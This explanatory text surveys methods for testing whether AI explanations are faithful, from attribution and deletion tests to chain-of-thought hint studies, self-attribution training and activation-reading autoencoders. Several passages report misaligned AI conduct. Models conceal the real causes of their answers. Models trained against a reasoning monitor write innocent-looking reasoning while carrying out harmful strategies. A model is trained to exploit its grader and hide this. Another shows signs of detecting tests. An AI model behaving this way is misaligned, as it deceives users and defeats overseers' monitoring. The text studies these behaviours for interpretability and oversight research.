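A system can also guarantee a good sufficiency result by design if one part selects a passage and another answers after reading only that passage. DeYoung and colleagues consider these highlights faithful by construction, and measure only how well they agree with people's highlights. The design guarantees that the second part read only the passage, but doesn't show why the first part chose it. If the first part passes on "idiots" only when "Welsh" is also in the comment, the highlight on "idiots" doesn't show that condition.

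### Comparing methods on equal amounts of text

Deleting whole words can leave unnatural text, so some newer tests use the attribution scores as probabilities. In the graded sufficiency test, a word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of staying, and the evaluator averages the results over many random draws. In the graded comprehensiveness test, the same word has an 80% chance of being masked.

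In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that a method can do well on the sufficiency version simply by giving words higher scores. They used this version to compare explanations of Llama 3.1, an open language model with eight billion parameters, on film reviews. Random scores got 0.132 and Integrated Gradients got 0.089, where higher is better, so the random scores appeared to be the better explanation. But the random scores kept about 80 words of a review on average, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. The model's output stayed closer to the original because more of the review was left.

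Their correction raises every score to the same power, chosen so that each method keeps the same average share of words. Suppose the evaluator wants to keep 60% of a two-word text whose words score 0.81 and 0.09. Their average is 0.45, which is too low. Raising both to the power ½ gives 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.6. The words' ranking by score stays the same.

After this correction, random scores came last in the sufficiency test, averaging 0.427 over five datasets, while the other methods averaged between 0.459 and 0.505. The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring, because random scores averaged 0.779, slightly above attention and two more elaborate methods. On one dataset, most methods beat random scores at sufficiency only when about half of the words or more remained. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the methods rank the most important words badly or the model needs more context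 to do the task.

The same problem may affect comparisons between models. Muscato and colleagues applied graded tests without this correction to ten versions of hate speech classifiers trained on HateXplain. The version whose attention agreed best with people, with an AUPRC of 0.798, had the lowest graded comprehensiveness, 0.386. The version with the highest graded comprehensiveness, 0.652, had an AUPRC of 0.745. Its attention was also spread over more words, so the test may have masked more of the text.

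### Deleting and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a model can lose because deleting part of its input makes the input unfamiliar. Their network classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour. A new network trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information had survived the deletion, but the original network could not use it.

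Their test, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), therefore trains a new network after the deletion. An attribution method first ranks the pixels of every training and test image. The evaluator replaces the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, trains a network from scratch on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy counts in the method's favour. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each setting to average out differences between training runs.

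They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed 75% of the features and started removing the useful ones.

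On three sets of photographs, plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking or an edge detector, which marks outlines without using the network. SmoothGrad did not beat the random ranking either. Two related methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the gradients of the altered copies before averaging them, and VarGrad uses the variance of those gradients.

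ROAR's main weakness is that the retrained network may rely on different features from the network being explained. In the earlier example of two thermometers that always agree, a model might output the reading of a and ignore b. A correct explanation attributes the output entirely to a. If the evaluator deletes a and retrains, the new model can use b and lose no accuracy, so the correct explanation appears worthless. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of the information is deleted, which is one reason they test several levels of deletion.

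*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels. If a method accurately marks every pixel of a bird, deleting them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the network may recognise the bird from its shape.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more general problem by blurring the attribution maps before the deletion. A blurred map is computed only from the original, so it cannot contain more information about the network. But blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, which covered three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of deletion. Blurring also helped in 78 of 81 comparisons in ROAD, a later test meant to correct some of ROAR's faults.

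Song and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the deleted area. They deleted half of each image in a set of bird photographs, without using any network to choose the pixels. Retrained networks were 71% accurate when the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 28% accurate when they formed a single randomly placed rectangle, because neighbouring pixels could no longer supply the missing information. By ROAR's standard, the rectangle would be a much better explanation, although it has nothing to do with what the network used. This also weakens the case for SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that these two methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed more widely scattered pixels, so the shape of the deletions may account for part of the two methods' lead.

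### The dispute over attention

Deletion results are relevant to a long debate about attention weights, in which the two sides disagreed mainly about what a test proves. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace reported that attention weights often correlate weakly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights can lead to similar predictions. If the weights could have fallen on other words without changing the output, it is hard to see how they explain that output.

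A single attention step can show the second finding. Suppose the step's inputs are "Welsh" and "idiots", each with a value of 0.9. If the weight on "idiots" is a, the weight on "Welsh" is 1 − a, and the output is 0.9a + 0.9(1 − a) = 0.9. The output therefore stays the same even if almost all of the weight moves from one word to the other.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). According to Shilpika and colleagues, their position is that the value of attention as an explanation depends on how one defines and tests explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that finding alternative weights separately for each input does not show that a trained network would produce them. They also argued that an output can have more than one valid explanation. The example above supports this, since either word would have been enough to produce the output.

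The example also shows that little can be concluded from a single input. If the step reads "idiots" and "sing" instead, with values of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights make a large difference. Reducing the weight on "idiots" from 0.95 to 0.05 lowers the output from 0.86 to 0.14. Weak correlation with other measures doesn't settle the question either, because correctly computed measures can disagree, as occlusion and Shapley values do about "Welsh idiots".

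Testing the attention weights themselves is more useful than judging attention in general. On the film reviews in ERASER, deleting the words with the most attention had about twice the effect of deleting random words, but less than deleting the words LIME scored highest. In Huang and Chan's corrected tests on Llama and Mistral, another open model, the last layer's attention weights did better than random scores on sufficiency but only about as well on comprehensiveness. The weights therefore contain some information about what affected the output, but a moderator could not rely on them to show every important word. DeYoung and colleagues also cite work by Pruthi and others showing that developers can train a network to have misleading attention weights.

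### Planted causes

Researchers can test explanations against a known cause by training a model to rely on a cue they chose in advance. They train it on data in which a false cue predicts the label, such as a small mark in the corner of every photograph of one class. The model may not learn to use the cue, so they must then check that it does, for instance by adding the mark to other photographs and seeing whether the predicted label changes. Finally, they test whether an explanation reveals the cue.

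*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* uses a similar test, with two-object images in which the researchers knew which object determined the label. The saliency methods did well, but the researchers knew where to look and each possible cause was a separate object. Someone checking a real system may not know that there is a false cue.

In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained image models to rely on cues the researchers had chosen, then tested whether three kinds of explanation revealed those cues. Feature attributions highlighted parts of the image, concept methods measured the influence of ideas such as "stripes", and a third group ranked training examples by their effect on the output. All three were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially when the cue was hard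 to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions could also suggest that a model relied on a cue when it did not.

A highlight shows only which part of the input the model used, so someone who sees a blurred background highlighted might think the model had detected grass or sky. The word "Posting", which revealed the fault in the classifier of messages about religion, was much easier to notice because it was visible and plainly had nothing to do with either class. "Welsh" is between the two in how easy it is to notice. A moderator who already suspected the filter would notice a highlight on it, but another might take it as part of the insult.

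When a method misses a planted cue, researchers can tell that it failed because they know the right answer. Success is harder to generalise from, because planted cues are usually simpler and stronger than the mixture of partial causes in a real model. A method that finds a mark in the corner of a photograph may still miss a subtle effect of wording. The test also uses models built for the purpose, so passing it does not show that the explanation a moderator sees for another model is correct.

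### Changing the model's internal state

Besides changing the input or the training, researchers with access to a network can change its *activations*, the numbers that its parts compute while processing an input. In *activation patching*, they run the network on two inputs and record the activations. They then rerun it on the first input, replacing one part's activation with the value recorded for the second. If the output changes to match the second input's, that part carries information that caused the original outputs to differ.

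Suppose the comment filter is a network with one part that detects insults and another that detects "Welsh". It gives "Welsh choir sings tonight" a score of 0.9 and "The choir sings tonight" a score of 0.1. If we run the first comment again but give the "Welsh" part the value it had for the second, the score falls to 0.1. Doing the same with the insult part changes nothing, because neither comment contains an insult. The experiment shows that "Welsh" caused the high score and where in the network its effect arises.

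Here too, a test can miss one cause when another is enough to produce the same output, so for "Welsh idiots" a researcher has to switch off the insult part before testing the "Welsh" part.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a well-known experiment of this general kind on a language model. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The question does not name the state, so reaching the correct answer, Austin, requires an intermediate step. They used a diagram of how the model's internal features influence one another and found a feature associated with Texas that became active before the model answered.

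The diagram was only a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas feature and put one associated with California in its place, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than suppressing the Texas feature alone would have been, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but only a fairly specific change would make it name the capital of California.

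This result doesn't fully support the name "Texas". Replacing a feature that meant "the answer is Austin" with one that meant "the answer is Sacramento" would have produced the same change. A question about Texas with a different answer could distinguish the two interpretations. People usually name such features by looking at the inputs that activate them most, and Šekrst and Geld note that a name can fit those inputs by describing something that merely accompanies the feature's real role.

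A single part of a large network usually takes part in many unrelated computations, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey and colleagues therefore worked with a substitute called a *cross-layer transcoder*, trained to imitate the original network while keeping its components separate and readable. The Texas feature belongs to this substitute. A test that compares only outputs cannot distinguish two mechanisms that produce the same outputs, so the substitute's parts may not correspond to any parts of the original.

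The experiment reduces this problem because Lindsey and colleagues observed the effect in the original model, Claude, which answered "Sacramento". If the substitute had seriously misrepresented the computation, its predictions about Claude's answers would tend to fail. Šekrst and Geld treat the case as the best available standard for this reason, but note that it still depends on the substitute.

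This kind of evidence is hard to produce at scale. Each diagram took a lot of human work, as well as computing to train the transcoder, and people use commercial models billions of times a day. A newer technique, the *natural language autoencoder*, produces descriptions with much less effort. One copy of the model turns an activation into a few phrases of English, a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from those phrases, and training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. In three Claude models, the reconstructions recovered about 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

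Šekrst and Geld argue that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could do this without saying what the activation represents, just as a postal address identifies a house without describing it. They give more weight to cases in which researchers also altered the model's state. In one case, the description of Claude's state partway through a rhyming couplet suggested that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The line then ended with "mouse" about half the time.

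Even a successful intervention may leave it unclear what an internal state represents. Some descriptions suggested that Claude believed it was being tested. Researchers compared tests with real use, made test prompts more realistic, and pushed the model's internal state in both directions. The measure of this supposed belief changed as they expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. But a state that registered only that a prompt looked artificial or had the format of a standard test would have responded the same way.

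## Explanations a language model writes about itself

Few readers see a model's activations or attribution scores. Chatbot users are more likely to see an explanation the model wrote itself, in the same fluent English as its answer. Suppose the website replaces its comment filter with a chatbot. A moderator pastes in "Welsh choir sings tonight", adds "I think this is an insult", and asks whether to remove it. The chatbot answers "Remove".

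Four kinds of text might explain this answer. The first is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The second is the reason the model gives afterwards if the moderator asks why. The third is a *self-attribution*, in which the model states which supplied information its answer depended on, such as the moderator's remark. Many readers assume that a citation also shows what the answer depended on. The fourth is an English description of the model's activations, written by a separate program such as a natural language autoencoder.

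| Kind of text | When it appears | What it is based on | What training or testing usually rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Before the answer | The prompt and the text so far | A correct final answer |
| Reason given afterwards | After the answer | The prompt, the answer and any reasoning | An explanation that people like |
| Citation or self-attribution | With the answer | The prompt, the answer and any reasoning | A source that supports the answer |
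| Description of activations | In a separate run | Numbers from inside the model | A description from which a program can rebuild the numbers |

None of these rewards depends directly on whether the text gives the real cause of the answer. To reward that, developers would first have to find the cause, which takes experiments like those in the previous section. Fluency is much easier to reward, because a person or another model can judge it just by reading.

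### A reason given after the answer

A reason given after an answer cannot have caused it, but it could still describe the cause correctly. Lindsey and colleagues (2025), who carried out the Texas experiment, also studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 adds 36 and 59. They found that the network combined memorised patterns, such as adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, with features that did calculations. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method schools teach: add 6 and 9, write 5 and carry 1. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that this account leaves out the memorised patterns.

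The arithmetic in the explanation is correct, and anyone can use it to confirm that the sum is 95. The only error is in its account of what the network did, which readers can't detect from the text. The training data probably contained many descriptions of carrying digits, which would make the model likely to reply with one.

People can also give plausible but false explanations of their own choices. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment by Johansson and colleagues (2005) in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. On some trials the researchers secretly swapped the photographs and asked participants to explain their choice. Many did not notice, and gave reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. These reasons sounded much like those for real choices. The researchers could tell they were false only because they had recorded the original choice, and a chatbot's user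 usually has no comparable record of what produced its answer.

### Reasoning written before the answer

The model reads its chain of thought while producing the answer, so this text can be part of the cause without being an explanation. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a person solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds. Before each reset, the person can read the board and add one word. They would write whatever they needed to continue, perhaps in private abbreviations, and leave out any calculation they could finish within the ten seconds, so an onlooker could easily misread the board.

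Levy and colleagues also give a numerical example. The Catalan numbers begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, and a program can compute each one from those before it. The program would work equally well if it added 10 to each number before writing it down and subtracted 10 when reading it back. It would then write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. The program could not compute 42 without these written numbers, but a reader who took them at face value would be wrong about every step. The example shows only that text a program relies on can mislead a reader, not how often real models write such text.

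Some training methods reward only the final answer, so the reasoning can take any form that helps to reach it. Rewarding the reasoning directly can make it misleading. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and others in which part of the reward depended on a monitor's assessment of the models' reasoning. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while still carrying out harmful strategies.

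### The hint experiments

In most tests of chains of thought, researchers have planted a cause for the model's answer in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed this pattern, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. In their chains of thought, the models argued for the wrong answers on other grounds and never mentioned the pattern.

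Chen and colleagues (2025) put an answer in the prompt as a hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In a study by Chua and Evans, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no special training in reasoning. Training for longer reasoning therefore seems to make a model more likely to mention hints. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 also suggest that the rate depends on which hints are used, so neither is a general measure of the model's faithfulness.

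### Four criteria for a faithful chain of thought

Barez and colleagues set out four criteria, using the example of a right-angled triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. A model asked for its perimeter would normally work out that the third side is 13 cm and add the three lengths to get 30 cm.

- *Causal relevance*: each step matters to the answer. If replacing a step with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, the step fails.
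- *Causal dependence*: the answer really comes from the stated reasoning. If the prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" and the model copies it without mentioning the hint, the earlier steps are not the reason for its answer.
- *Completeness*: the text includes every critical cause, though it need not record every internal calculation.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning follows the proper standards, such as those of logic or law.

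Barez and colleagues call the criteria jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason badly. The second view fits better with the meaning of faithfulness, since a faithful account of bad reasoning has to include the bad step.

Models also sometimes write an error and then ignore it. In one example, a model calculates a triangle's longest side as 16 cm, then uses 13 cm for that side when adding up the perimeter and gets the right answer. Anyone who followed the written steps would get a different answer, so the model must have done some of the work outside the text.

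Deleting a reasoning step and checking whether the answer changes is an imperfect test of causal relevance, as "Welsh idiots" has already illustrated. Barez and colleagues describe deleting the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144. The model still answered 12, which they take as evidence that the step had little causal effect. But the model may also have memorised the answer, in which case either the step or the memory would have been enough to produce it. The result therefore shows that the model didn't need the step, but doesn't show that the model ignored it.

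Some researchers think that part of the difference between a language model's written explanation and its computation comes from how the network is built. A network working out 24 ÷ 3 may retrieve a stored answer, match the problem to a multiplication table and do the division all at once, whereas a written explanation describes one method at a time.

Many researchers rely on such accounts anyway. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, and found that 21.7% relied on the reasoning text to show what the model had computed. Among the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did.

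### Whether hint tests exaggerate the problem

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests count an explanation as unfaithful when it is only incomplete. A short explanation has to leave things out, but what it includes may still be accurate.

They first reproduced the usual result on three small open models. Their hints were a sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion, a tag in the question's metadata, and black squares that marked an option. In at least 80% of the cases where a hint changed the answer, the reasoning did not mention the hint.

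They then tested the same reasoning by replacing the whole text with three dots. If the reasoning had no effect on the answer, the answer would have stayed the same, but it changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one. In another test, they altered the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time. For one of the models, at least half of the cases they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer. A third model showed the reverse pattern, in which the dots had more effect and unlearning had less, so the two tests do not measure the same thing.

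Their most informative test separates two routes by which a hint can act. It can influence the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(hint, old reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new reasoning) − p(no hint, old reasoning)

The model wrote the old reasoning without the hint and the new reasoning with it. If p is 0.1 with neither change, 0.3 when only the hint is added, and 0.5 when only the reasoning is replaced, the direct effect is 0.2 and the indirect effect is 0.4. Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect of the professor's hint for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

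This shows that the text was part of the cause. The hint, a professor's opinion, led the model to write different arguments, and those arguments led to the hinted answer. But someone reading the arguments would see why the answer might be right without learning that the professor's opinion had prompted them.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses mentioned the hint. For Google's Gemma 3 and the professor's hint, this chance reached almost 90% with 16 responses. They take the rise as a sign that single responses are often incomplete. However, the chance rises with k even if a model only occasionally mentions the hint. If each response had an independent 10% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be about 81% (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A moderator normally reads one response, so the figure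 for a single response matters more. For the metadata and the black squares, extra responses made little difference in the small models.

The model that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions was also unreliable. Only 36% of the texts it flagged acknowledged the hint, and it flagged only 31% of all the texts that did. They repeated the tests with dots and unlearning on texts that contained no words from the hint, and their findings did not change.

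The disagreement is partly about what "faithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava show that reasoning can affect an answer while omitting a hint, but Barez and colleagues would still call that reasoning incomplete. If the moderator's remark changed the chatbot's answer from "Keep" to "Remove", the remark was the decisive cause, and reasoning that omits it has the same fault as a highlight that omits "Welsh".

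### What reasoning text can still reveal

*RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tested reasoning by inserting an argument for a different answer at the start of a model's reasoning and letting the model continue, rather than by looking for mentions of a hint. To pass, the model had to keep its reasoning and answer consistent or justify any change of position. The inserted argument also had to change either the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer.

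Twelve open models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because their reasoning was inconsistent with their answer. Failures were most common in mathematics and programming. Comparisons within model families suggested that adding rewards for correct answers to training on examples could make reasoning less faithful, even when accuracy did not fall. Accuracy was a poor predictor of faithfulness after Han and colleagues adjusted for differences between models and tasks.

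The second condition is debatable because a model that correctly dismisses a bad argument without ever changing its conclusion counts as a failure. This objection does not affect the larger group of failures, in which the text contradicted itself.

Reasoning text is more useful for detecting problems than for ruling them out. Barez and colleagues accept that a model may need to write down intermediate steps on hard tasks, so the text can show a plan before the model carries it out. Baker and others used reasoning text to detect agents that were cheating on their tasks. A monitor can act on a passage that reveals cheating even if the rest of the reasoning is incomplete, but finding no such passage is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

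Models' written reasoning may be becoming a weaker source of evidence. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Whether a model names what its answer depended on

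A self-attribution, in which a model names the information it relied on, is easier to check than a chain of thought because it makes a narrower claim. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with a suggestion such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". Each model had to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information it had relied on, or "none". The researchers checked these attributions by removing the information and asking again.

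When a model gave the suggested answer, they asked the same question four times without the suggestion. They called the suggestion *influential* if the model gave that answer at most once in the four runs, and *non-influential* if it did so at least three times. They left out cases where it did so exactly twice. A suggestion the model had not followed also counted as non-influential.

They would ask the chatbot about "Welsh choir sings tonight" four times without the moderator's remark. The chatbot should have named the remark as influential if it answered "Keep" each time, and written "none" if it answered "Remove" each time, since the remark would then have made no difference.

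Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions. A model that always names the suggestion, or never does, scores 0.50. The table gives results for six of the models.

| Model | Named influential suggestions | Named non-influential suggestions | Balanced accuracy |
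|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |

Nine of the eleven models named between 1% and 31% of the suggestions that had determined their answers. The other two, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5 mini, named a larger share but also named many suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini's line contained almost no information.

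These models did not often follow wrong suggestions, which influenced their answers to 0.6% to 5.9% of trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% of questions about common misconceptions. When a model did follow one, the user usually got no warning.

### Training models to attribute their answers

One possible remedy is to train a model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning. Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples that included an added sentence whenever a suggestion had shaped the answer. The model's reasoning then reported such influences with a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final answers scored 0.50, the same as guessing. The model could acknowledge a suggestion in reasoning that the user never saw, then write "none" in the line that the user did see. Instructing a model without this training to name only information that had changed its answer also barely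 helped, with a score of 0.51.

The paper's own method, CREDIT, trains the final line directly. The model first answers questions using supplied information. The removal test shows which information influenced each answer, and a program uses the result to correct the last line of the response, leaving the reasoning and the answer unchanged. The model then trains on the corrected responses. The labels come from the model's own answers, so no person has to write them.

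CREDIT raised Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy from 0.49 to 0.86. The trained model missed 14% of influential suggestions and wrongly credited 14% of the others. Across four open models, scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.80 before training and from 0.85 to 0.90 after. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the corrected lines among the training examples, the score was only 0.50, so the improvement came from the labels rather than from practice in writing such lines.

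A simple rule can account for part of the high score. A model rarely gives a wrong suggested answer unless the suggestion influenced it, so a rule that names the suggestion as an influence whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89. The rule does no better than chance on harder cases, where the model agrees with the user but might have given the same answer anyway. On these cases, Qwen3-8B improved from 0.49 to 0.77.

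The trained Qwen3-8B still made errors in 339 of 2,121 responses, about one in six. Annotators examined 100 of these errors, 50 false attributions and 50 omissions. In 48 of the false attributions, the model would have given the same answer anyway, yet each one ended with "I would not have given this answer without it". In 32 of the omissions, the model presented an answer it had taken from the prompt as its own knowledge, and 18 of those answers were wrong.

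The skill also transferred only partly. A model trained on user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and other AI systems' answers got better at naming question metadata, which was not part of its training. It hardly improved on notes in the *system prompt*, the instructions a company gives a chatbot before the user writes anything. Users normally cannot see those instructions, so they need attribution most there. Training on user suggestions alone made Qwen3-8B worse at crediting search results.

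Like occlusion, the removal test can miss the influence of redundant information. If two documents in a prompt each contain the answer, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, and the test labels both as non-influential even if the model would have answered differently with both removed. Zhou and colleagues avoided this by pairing sources that supported different answers. They also warn that "none" means only that removing the information would not have changed the answer, so the model may still have used it.

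### Why a supporting source may not be the cause

Chatbots that search the web often cite sources for their answers. Researchers usually test these citations by checking whether the cited page supports the answer, but a system can pass that test by citing many pages, whether or not it used them. Suppose a chatbot answers that Canberra is the capital of Australia and cites an encyclopedia. The page supports the answer, but the model would almost certainly have given the same answer without it. It is worse if the chatbot takes a claim from an anonymous forum post and cites a government page that happens to agree, because the page supports the claim but the citation misleads readers about where the claim came from.

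In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, whether the untrained Qwen3-8B credited a source depended much more on the kind of source than on whether the source had influenced its answer. When they presented an answer as the top result of a web search, the model credited the result in 94% of the cases where it was influential and in 49% of those where it was not. When they presented answers as user suggestions, it credited none of the influential ones.

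They found a similar fault with longer passages, using 200 science questions from the published test *FaithEval*, each paired with a passage arguing for a wrong answer. The untrained model tended to credit the passage even when it had made no difference, and its balanced accuracy was 0.66. CREDIT raised this to between 0.77 and 0.84.

A reader needs a supporting source to check whether an answer is true, but has to remove the source and ask the chatbot again to find out where the answer came from. This matters most when the reader counts the answer as a second opinion. If the chatbot says "Remove" only because the moderator suggested it, the site still has only the moderator's opinion.

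### Turning activations into text

The natural language autoencoders of the previous section use two copies of a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the copy that describes an activation the *verbaliser*, and the copy that rebuilds the activation from the description the *reconstructor*. The verbaliser receives the activation where a word's embedding would normally go, and is asked to describe that activation rather than to explain itself.

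If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training tries to reduce the squared distance between them, ‖h − ĥ‖². The score compares this error with that of a program that always guesses the average activation:

score = 1 − (average error ÷ average error of that guess)

If the guess has an error of 10 and the reconstructor has an error of 3, the score is 0.7. The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by trial and error, and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor makes a smaller error using its description.

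Nothing in this objective requires readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. Two measures make the descriptions readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both parts on summaries that Claude wrote when asked to imagine what a language model would be attending to at the end of a passage. A penalty then keeps the verbaliser close to the style of those summaries.

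The method has helped find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the Russian reply. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies in the original language.

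In another case, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate diagram of influences inside the network supported this.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the method on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the program that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents that could read the descriptions worked out the cause of the behavior without seeing the training data, which agents using earlier tools could not do reliably. The grading rules for this test gave credit for evidence from inside the model, after the researchers found that an older version had undervalued it.

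The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about a Korean dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims did not fall during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check their conclusions by other means. They can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they have no similar record for checking a claim about what the model was doing.

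### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. In their imagined example, a description links a state to apologetic words such as "sorry", then gives its purpose as making bad news sound gentler. The reconstructor may be able to recover the activation from the link to those words alone. If so, deleting the stated purpose would not make the reconstruction less accurate, and replacing it with a false one would matter only if the new wording changed the reconstructed activation.

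Evidence from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues may not settle this. They found that deleting true claims from the descriptions harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but all the claims they tested were about the text the model was reading, not the purpose of its internal states. Deleting false claims on a related subject also did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones. Šekrst and Geld take this to mean that the score rises with closeness to the right subject, and that true claims do well because they are usually the closest.

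Other researchers have since shown that an autoencoder can score well even when its descriptions are mostly false. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and asked Claude to write false summaries for the first stage of training. The resulting autoencoder scored 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started from ordinary summaries. When Claude checked the claims in the descriptions against the text, it graded only 0.7% as true, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary version. The ordinary version's figure had itself fallen from 21% during reconstruction training.

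One likely reason is that both versions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, which is the part of the description that contributes most to the reconstruction. Training does remove some kinds of nonsense. When the researchers ended every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within 100 training steps because it took up space without improving the score.

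Descriptions may be more accurate for larger models. In the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were true, as were 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. But its reconstruction score, 0.61, was lower than that of either small version, so a high score does not mean the descriptions are true.

Šekrst and Geld also see a practical difficulty in checking descriptions by other means. For an ordinary fault such as the Russian replies, researchers could search the training data. Checking is hardest for hidden goals or deliberate deception, where developers most want the tool, because nobody has an independent record to compare the description with.

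Anthropic still sees a growing need for tools that read activations. According to Lindsey, it is more urgent to improve, test and deploy these monitors because models may come to do more of their thinking without writing it down.

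## Procedural explanations and the legal duty to give them

A procedural explanation covers the steps and people outside the model, which even a perfect reading of the model's activations would leave out. Courts and legislatures have paid more attention to this kind of explanation than to highlights, which is unsurprising because judges often have to decide whether somebody followed a procedure.

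### One removal from start to finish

Suppose the filter removes the comment "Welsh choir sings tonight" and its writer asks how that happened. A full procedural explanation would describe the eight stages the comment went through.

| Stage | What the explanation states |
|---|---|
| Data source | The text of the comment, and nothing else about its author |
| Data preparation | A program stripped out formatting and quoted text |
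| Model version | Release 4.2 of the filter, in use since 1 February |
| Score | 0.9 |
| Threshold | 0.5, which the head of moderation chose in January |
| Human involvement | None before the removal |
| Outcome | Comment removed, no penalty for the account |
| Route of appeal | A moderator looks at the comment if its author objects within 14 days |

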